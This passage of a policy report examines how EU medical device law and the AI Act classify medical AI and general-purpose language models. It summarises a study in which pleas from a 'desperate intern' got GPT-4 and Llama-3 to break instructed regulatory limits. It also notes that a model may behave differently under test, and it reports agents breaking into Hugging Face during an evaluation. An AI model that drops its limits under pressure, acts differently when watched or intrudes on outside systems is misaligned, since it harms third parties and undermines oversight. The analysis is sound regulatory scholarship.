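2. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The MDR is in Annex I, and the app is a medical device.
3. The law in question must require an outside body to assess the product. A Class IIa device needs a notified body, so the app is high-risk.

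The melanoma version of the app, in Class III, is also in the high-risk tier. The make-up version is not a medical device and is not high-risk.

An ordinary Class I device fails the third step because its maker certifies it without a notified body. According to MDCG, Class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments pass it, because a notified body checks part of the work. A Class I device could also be high-risk through Annex III, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients. A device's class can make its AI high-risk, but high-risk status under the Act does not raise the device's class.

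Devices that a hospital makes for its own use also fail the third step, because the law does not require an outside assessor for them. A tool that a hospital builds to detect strokes could therefore fall outside Article 6(1), however serious a mistake would be. The requirement for an outside assessor is an imperfect measure of danger. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would make the conditions for in-house devices more flexible and let one hospital transfer a device to another when that serves patients or public health.

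#### What the maker of the acne app must do

Under the MDR, the maker needs a quality system, a risk-management process, a technical file and a clinical evaluation. The AI Act adds requirements for the data used to train, tune and test the model. Suppose nearly all the training photographs show pale skin. A good clinical evaluation might reveal that the app performs badly on dark skin, but the Act also requires the maker to examine the training data for this kind of gap.

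The maker must also design the app so that it records events automatically and a pharmacist can oversee it. The pharmacy is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. It must follow the instructions, keep the logs and assign a competent person to oversee the app. Device law has no exact counterpart to the deployer, because an MDR "user" can also be a patient.

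The maker can do much of this work once. It prepares a single technical file and can add the AI requirements to its existing quality system. But the MDCG stresses that combining the paperwork does not exempt the maker from any requirement in either law.

### The proposed new Rule 11

Because Article 6(1) depends on device classes, a change to the MDR can move products into or out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a rewritten Rule 11 of the MDR that would put some software in a lower class.

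Lawyers disagree about how much software would move down to Class I. Some think much of the software now in Class IIa would move there, while others think most medical software would still be in a class that requires a notified body. Only a move into Class I could change whether the AI Act treats software as high-risk. Software that dropped from Class III to IIb, or from IIb to IIa, would face a lighter check under the MDR but remain high-risk under the Act.

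The acne app could move to Class I through its maker's statement of purpose, since an error is unlikely to do serious harm. The maker would then no longer need an outside check by a notified body. Under Article 6(1), the high-risk requirements would also no longer apply, including the duties to examine training data for bias and to keep logs.

This gives makers a stronger reason to describe their products modestly. A modest description can be honest, and the lighter rules may be proportionate for a tool that only recognises acne. The risk comes from products that people predictably use for more than the label claims, such as an acne app that customers also point at moles.

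### The dispute over double regulation

The same Commission proposal would also move the MDR, and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. This could make the first change almost irrelevant to the Act.

The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Section B covers cars, aircraft and other products with their own approval systems. Most of the Act does not apply to these products, but the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later rules for each sector. If devices moved to Section B, the requirements would no longer apply directly, even to Class III devices.

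#### The deal of May 2026

Parliament took up the idea early in 2026 while debating the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill to amend the AI Act. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticises amendments from two parliamentary committees that would have moved devices to Section B. The campaign group argues that devices would still have carried the high-risk label, but without meaningful obligations. Supporters of the plan wanted to write similar requirements into the MDR, but the group replied that this would not close the gap.

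The member states, negotiating through the Council, wanted both laws to keep applying. In the provisional deal of 7 May 2026, the negotiators moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the deal also lets the Commission limit duplicate requirements and gives makers of Annex I products wider access to supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes.

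The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for Annex III systems begin earlier, on 2 December 2027.

#### The device industry's case

The trade association MedTech Europe supported Parliament's plan. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that the notified bodies that already assess devices should check the AI requirements within the MDR procedure. The association says it does not want to abolish those requirements and had feared the Omnibus might remove them in the name of simplification. After the May deal, it called the revision of the MDR critical to addressing the remaining concerns.

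Europe's experience with the MDR gives the industry a reasonable argument about capacity. The EU began applying the regulation with very few notified bodies, and by December 2025 it had 51. It had to extend the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. About 90% of European device companies are small or medium-sized, so a second set of rules could be a heavy burden for them.

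The Commission estimates that its MDR proposal would save more than €3 billion a year. That figure covers the whole package, including longer-lasting certificates and fewer audits, so it doesn't measure the cost of applying the AI Act to devices. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, saying that its measures had "no viable alternatives" and that time was short. But leaving devices in Section A was an obvious alternative to moving them to Section B, and the negotiators chose it five months later.

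#### The case of the testing bodies and doctors

In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which act as notified bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the MDR reform could take devices out of the AI Act with little public attention. It asked how politicians could demand tests for AI while deleting the rules for it. Its members have a financial interest in the outcome because they earn fees from assessments, and device makers have an interest in paying for fewer of them.

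Doctors, who do not have that interest, have raised similar objections. CPME (2026), which represents Europe's doctors, wants to delete the provision that would move devices to Section B. It lists the safeguards that would no longer apply, including human oversight, transparency, and risk management for problems such as bias and gradual loss of performance. It also points out that the AI Act already offers device makers a simplified way to comply.

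The joint guidance supports the doctors on the main question. It states that the MDR and its sister regulation "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". Moving devices to Section B without adding new requirements to the MDR would therefore leave a gap. If the EU added equivalent requirements, much of the remaining disagreement would be about which law should contain them and how easily later legislators could weaken them.

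The amount of real duplication is harder to judge because the high-risk duties have not yet begun for any device, so both sides are arguing from predictions about cost and safety. The Act already avoids some duplication. Device makers report injuries under the MDR and need to report incidents under the Act only when they involve a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The proposed cuts to device checks would also affect AI checks, because the MDR's notified bodies would check the AI requirements too. For devices in Classes IIa and IIb, the European Commission would have notified bodies examine the technical file of only one representative device, which could stand for a company's entire portfolio. It would also allow audits every two years where no safety problem has appeared. Even if devices stayed in Section A, a notified body might examine one AI product closely and never examine the file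 of another.

#### The health committee's vote

Parliament's health committee voted on the MDR reform on 3 December 2026. The approved text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband said the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its complaint suggests that a full or partial exemption for devices is still under discussion.

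After the committee's vote, Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text before the law changes. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that their negotiations could start around the end of the year. The member states support simpler rules but want adjustments to the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Medical devices*. Until the two institutions agree, makers of AI devices must prepare for the duties that begin in August 2028 without knowing whether those duties will still apply to them.

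## General-purpose models and the limits of intended use, 2023 to 2026

A company trains a language model and sells access to it. An office worker uses the model to draft emails. A man with diabetes asks the company's chatbot whether to take the long-acting insulin he forgot last night. A software firm builds the model into a tool that proposes insulin doses to hospital nurses. The model is identical in all three cases, but its legal position is not:

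| Use | Device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | Not a device | Almost no duties |
| Chatbot that answers the insulin question | Not a device, if the company offers it for no medical purpose | Must tell users that they are talking to a machine |
| Hospital dosing tool | A device, which usually needs FDA clearance in the United States and falls in Class IIb or III in the EU | High-risk under Article 6, with duties from August 2028 |

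A nurse can check a dose recommended by a software tool against the patient's chart. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot for medical advice at home may have nobody to ask about the answer, yet device law does not require anyone to test the chatbot's medical answers before people rely on them.

Classification by intended use still works for the dosing tool, because its maker states a definite purpose. UpDoc is a real example, cleared for insulin and medication management in adults with type 2 diabetes, according to Tuan (2026), who runs the app developer Topflight Apps. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a European example, Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that received a CE mark as a Class IIb device in 2025. It uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and published research. Classification is harder for products without a definite purpose,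 and for the models underlying products that have one.

### Makers can disclaim a medical use

Most language models are outside the FDA's control because their suppliers state that they are not for medical advice (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*). Patients and doctors use them for medicine anyway. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, many of them through consumer tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not carry a CE mark as medical devices. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support did little to settle their regulatory status. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary on the doctors' website KevinMD, found that the guidance says little about symptom checkers and health chatbots.

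A disclaimer in the terms of service warns only the people who read it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models included disclaimers in their responses to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of language-model answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The study did not measure errors, so it does not show that the answers became more dangerous. But it does weaken a supplier's position if the supplier relies on a disclaimer that its product rarely repeats.

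### Answers go beyond the stated use

What a chatbot is used for can change within minutes, while the supplier's stated purpose stays the same. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* describes how one chatbot can move from explaining the terms in a pathology report to estimating the chance of recurrence, recommending an operation or interpreting chest symptoms.

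Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could prevent this. They used the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each conversation began by telling the model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation. It could therefore support a health professional's judgement, but it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. The researchers then made three requests:

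1. They asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient.
2. They described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose.
3. They made a plea for help from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do.

They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each request. They then repeated the procedure with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice, copied from the FDA's guidance.

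GPT-4 and Llama-3 both stayed within the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave advice that would make the software a device. Adding the 48 examples did not change those overall rates. In response to the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave such advice in 80% of cases without the examples and 68% with them, while Llama-3 gave it in 36% without them and 76% with them.

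The experiment measured whether models obeyed a regulatory boundary, not whether their advice was safe. A perfectly obedient model would have withheld advice to give naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose that untrained bystanders can use. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to accept, because their own examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an overdose. Aspirin is not standard first aid for any of these, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

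Both models are now long out of date, and current ones may follow such instructions better. In January 2026 the FDA also revised the guidance that the researchers had used as their standard. A later study, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, included the newer o4-mini, but it tested whether models could tell who needs care, not whether a developer can confine a model to a permitted role. The models were good at recognising emergencies. Only o4-mini and a variant of it did better than laypeople overall, and even they identified only half of the cases in which people could safely look after themselves. UpDoc's design avoids relying on the model to follow instructions, since a fixed protocol governs the care.

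#### The British workshop

In February 2026 Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop on the same problem as part of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out rules on real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates from industry, medicine, regulation and universities, not MHRA policy.

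One of the products was Nu, a language-model health coach that the company Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan wanted to add explanations of customers' blood tests. Delegates thought Nu might count as a medical device once it interpreted an individual's results or claimed to help manage a condition. They also found that what counts as "wellness" depends on who receives the advice. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily about lifestyle, but it could be medical for a patient on obesity medication.

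The delegates considered simple disclaimers insufficient and wanted a product's actual function and risks to determine whether it is a device. They also thought, less convincingly, that "You have this disease" suggested that a product was a device but that "You may have this disease" did not. A developer could train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis, and a frightened user would probably still act on it.

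Delegates also saw a commercial problem. If a regulated product refuses questions outside its tested purpose, customers can turn to a general-purpose chatbot that will answer them. Strict rules for devices could then send patients to products that nobody has assessed. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would protect the regulated products but also deprive people of correct answers, including advice to call an ambulance.

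### One fault can spread to many products

Suppose the model in the opening example sometimes confuses the two units for blood glucose. A reading of 10 in the unit used in much of Europe equals 180 in the American one, so a high reading could look dangerously low. The hospital tool, a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's telephone service could all inherit the fault. Each maker would investigate its own product, and a regulator reading their separate reports might not notice the common cause.

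Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) warns that a general-purpose model, which it calls a "foundation model", becomes a single point of failure when many developers build on it. It can also be unclear who should repair a fault, because the fault may come from the training data, the developer's later adjustments or the way a customer deploys the model.

Evidence is harder to pool for products built on general-purpose models than for ordinary devices. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant. Companies that build on a model alter it and add other software, so a fault in one product may be absent from another. The FDA's proposed master file would help only if the model's developer chose to submit one.

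### The supplier can change the model

The maker of the dosing tool may test it thoroughly in March and find in June that the supplier has replaced the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that suppliers continuously update commercial models and sometimes do not disclose the exact version. It advises researchers to record the dates on which they used a model and keep samples of its output, because they may not be able to query the same version again.

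*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* suggests that hospitals manage new model versions much as they manage the list of drugs their doctors may prescribe, by running new tests and recording who approved each change. To do this, hospitals need the supplier to notify them of changes. A device maker can negotiate a contract for a fixed version, but a small one has little power to make a large supplier maintain that version indefinitely.

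### Some dangers belong to no intended use

No supplier markets a general-purpose model for breaking into computers, so a system based on intended use has no class for that danger. A model that can write code for a bank's programmer can also write it for a thief. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of criminals using GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks people into revealing personal information. The model may have gained this ability when it learned to program in training, but the harm spread through public chatbots and other products. A device regulator examining the hospital dosing tool would have no reason to look for that harm.

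Device law considers some misuse, such as a doctor's probable use of a product for a purpose not on its label, but it identifies that misuse by comparing it with the product's stated use. A general-purpose model has no stated use to compare against, and the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the model may never have used it.

### Can the law look past the label?

The best reply to these complaints is that regulators do not have to accept everything a manufacturer writes about its product. A recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice partly supports this, although the case concerned a plastic wristband rather than AI.

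The German distributor Diagramm Halbach sold blank wristbands on which hospitals could print a patient's details. In its promotional material, the manufacturer cited statistics on medical errors and said the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. A trade association sued the distributor for failing to check for a CE mark. On 2 July 2026, in case C-427/24, the Court held that the wristbands were not medical devices.

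According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court required that the manufacturer's information about the product's use indicate a medical purpose and that the product be objectively capable of a medical function. The wristbands met neither condition because they identified patients, as a name badge would, and the error statistics were sales talk that did not describe a medical use.

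*Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026), from the law firm Heuking, argues that the second condition also stops manufacturers from escaping the MDR by not stating a medical purpose. CMS's *Preventive Healthcare* likewise warns that authorities or courts may overrule a "wellness" label on a product plainly designed to detect or treat disease.

These readings go further than the result of the case, which was that a product fell outside device law. If both conditions must hold, a medical function alone does not make a product a medical device. A court would also have to find that the supplier intended a medical purpose, perhaps from an advertisement that shows people asking about their symptoms. This test could cover a chatbot sold as a wellness coach, but would be harder to apply to one whose supplier consistently advertises help with writing and programming.

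Dropping the first condition would not help either. According to *Is my product a medical device?*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Sidley, software is more likely to be a device if it ranks possible diagnoses or suggests doses. Most capable general-purpose models can do both. If capability alone decided the matter, such a model would be a medical device even when it drafted emails, and the strictest applicable rule might put it in Class III. Sidley suggests that companies assess software function by function and separate the medical modules. A company can do this with a hospital's billing program but not with a language model, because the model has no separate medical module.

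### The AI Act's rules for the model itself

The AI Act therefore adds to its tiers a chapter on general-purpose models, which applies however customers use them. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

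Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, to train a model. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because very many businesses use it. The provider must then:

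- test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers some of what intended use leaves out. Testers can check whether a model helps with cyberattacks even though no customer has declared that purpose, and the maker of a dosing tool has a right to information about the model inside it. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a model goes on sale. The Commission's powers to enforce the chapter began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover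 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Is computing power a good measure?

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) criticises computing thresholds because the danger of an AI system depends heavily on where people use it. It addressed an American reporting rule, since revoked, whose threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use and so excluded every existing system. The complaint about context also applies to the EU's threshold, but the complaint about excluding every system does not, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

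Carpenter and Ezell add that developers can change a model's abilities after the main training run, and that more efficient methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A fixed computing threshold can therefore miss a dangerous small model while catching a large but harmless one. The advantage of using computing power is that it can be measured before anyone knows what a model can do, and data centre operators can observe large training runs.

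The EU's training-compute threshold is a poor measure of danger but more defensible as a trigger for scrutiny. The EU's presumption for models above the threshold leaves the provider to make the case for lighter treatment, as does the American rule that starts new types of medical device in Class III.

### Proposals for FDA-style approval

In a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop propose going further than the AI Act. Drawing on 20 expert interviews and published research, they argue that foundation models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. They recommend that a developer prove its case to a regulator, with outside audits, before releasing a model. Products for critical uses would need a second approval. They acknowledge that the cost could favour large companies and that the FDA's methods assess safety in narrow settings.

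The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because a tester can check whether a particular product is safe and does what its maker promises. But identifying all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance may be intractable. The FDA also weighs harm against benefit. A reviewer can measure whether a dosing tool keeps patients' glucose in range, but it is much less clear what benefit the developer of a general-purpose model would have to prove. The institute suggests looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, the institute would still require developers to document their models for those who test the applications.

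Carpenter and Ezell ask what has to be true before approval can work at all. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse the next step. Their comparison can be condensed as follows:

| Condition | Drugs and high-risk devices | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule or a particular device | Later changes can alter the risk and blur what counts as a new model |
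| Identifiable firms | Known companies sponsor each application | The main developers are known, but many others modify and deploy models |
| Measurable risks | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | Some harms have no known probability, and others nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Regulators can follow the trials | Developers' disclosures are incomplete and inconsistent |
| Visible development | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be detectable, smaller projects less so |

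They consider enforcement and the measurement of risk the greatest obstacles. Testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already thought of. For example, regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better during a test than in use.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not yet exist, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators had no power to refuse new drugs, and the present system took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough. That risk is a stronger reason to require testing and reporting now than to require approval decisions that regulators do not yet know how to make.

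Legislators have so far taken roughly that course. The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

### Harm before a product is on sale

Approval controls whether a product can be sold, but an AI system can do damage before then. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR examined their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). A rule that applied only on release would not have covered that evaluation.

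Carpenter and Ezell had identified this difference between drugs and AI two years earlier. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission for some activities that precede release, such as large training runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers notify regulators of large runs in advance.

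It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers tests run before a model goes on the market. The Act generally excludes research and testing at that stage, but its systemic-risk duties mention dangers that arise in development. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says that some lawyers think the research exemption applies to such tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month.

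The investigational device exemption applies before a device is sold, but copying it directly into AI regulation would not have covered the July test. The exemption's safeguards, such as informed consent, protect the people who take part in a study. An AI evaluation may have no human participants, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of one.

A law for AI could keep the procedure but apply it when a test gives a capable system tools that might harm outsiders. The developer would have to submit a plan for isolating the system, monitoring it and stopping the test. As with devices, a regulator could review the most dangerous tests and leave the rest to an independent board, so that routine evaluations would not have to wait for a government decision. Enforcement would be harder than for clinical trials, which involve hospitals and patients. A developer can run an evaluation on its own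 computers, often with far less computing power than training requires, so even a data centre operator that reported every large training run might not notice it.
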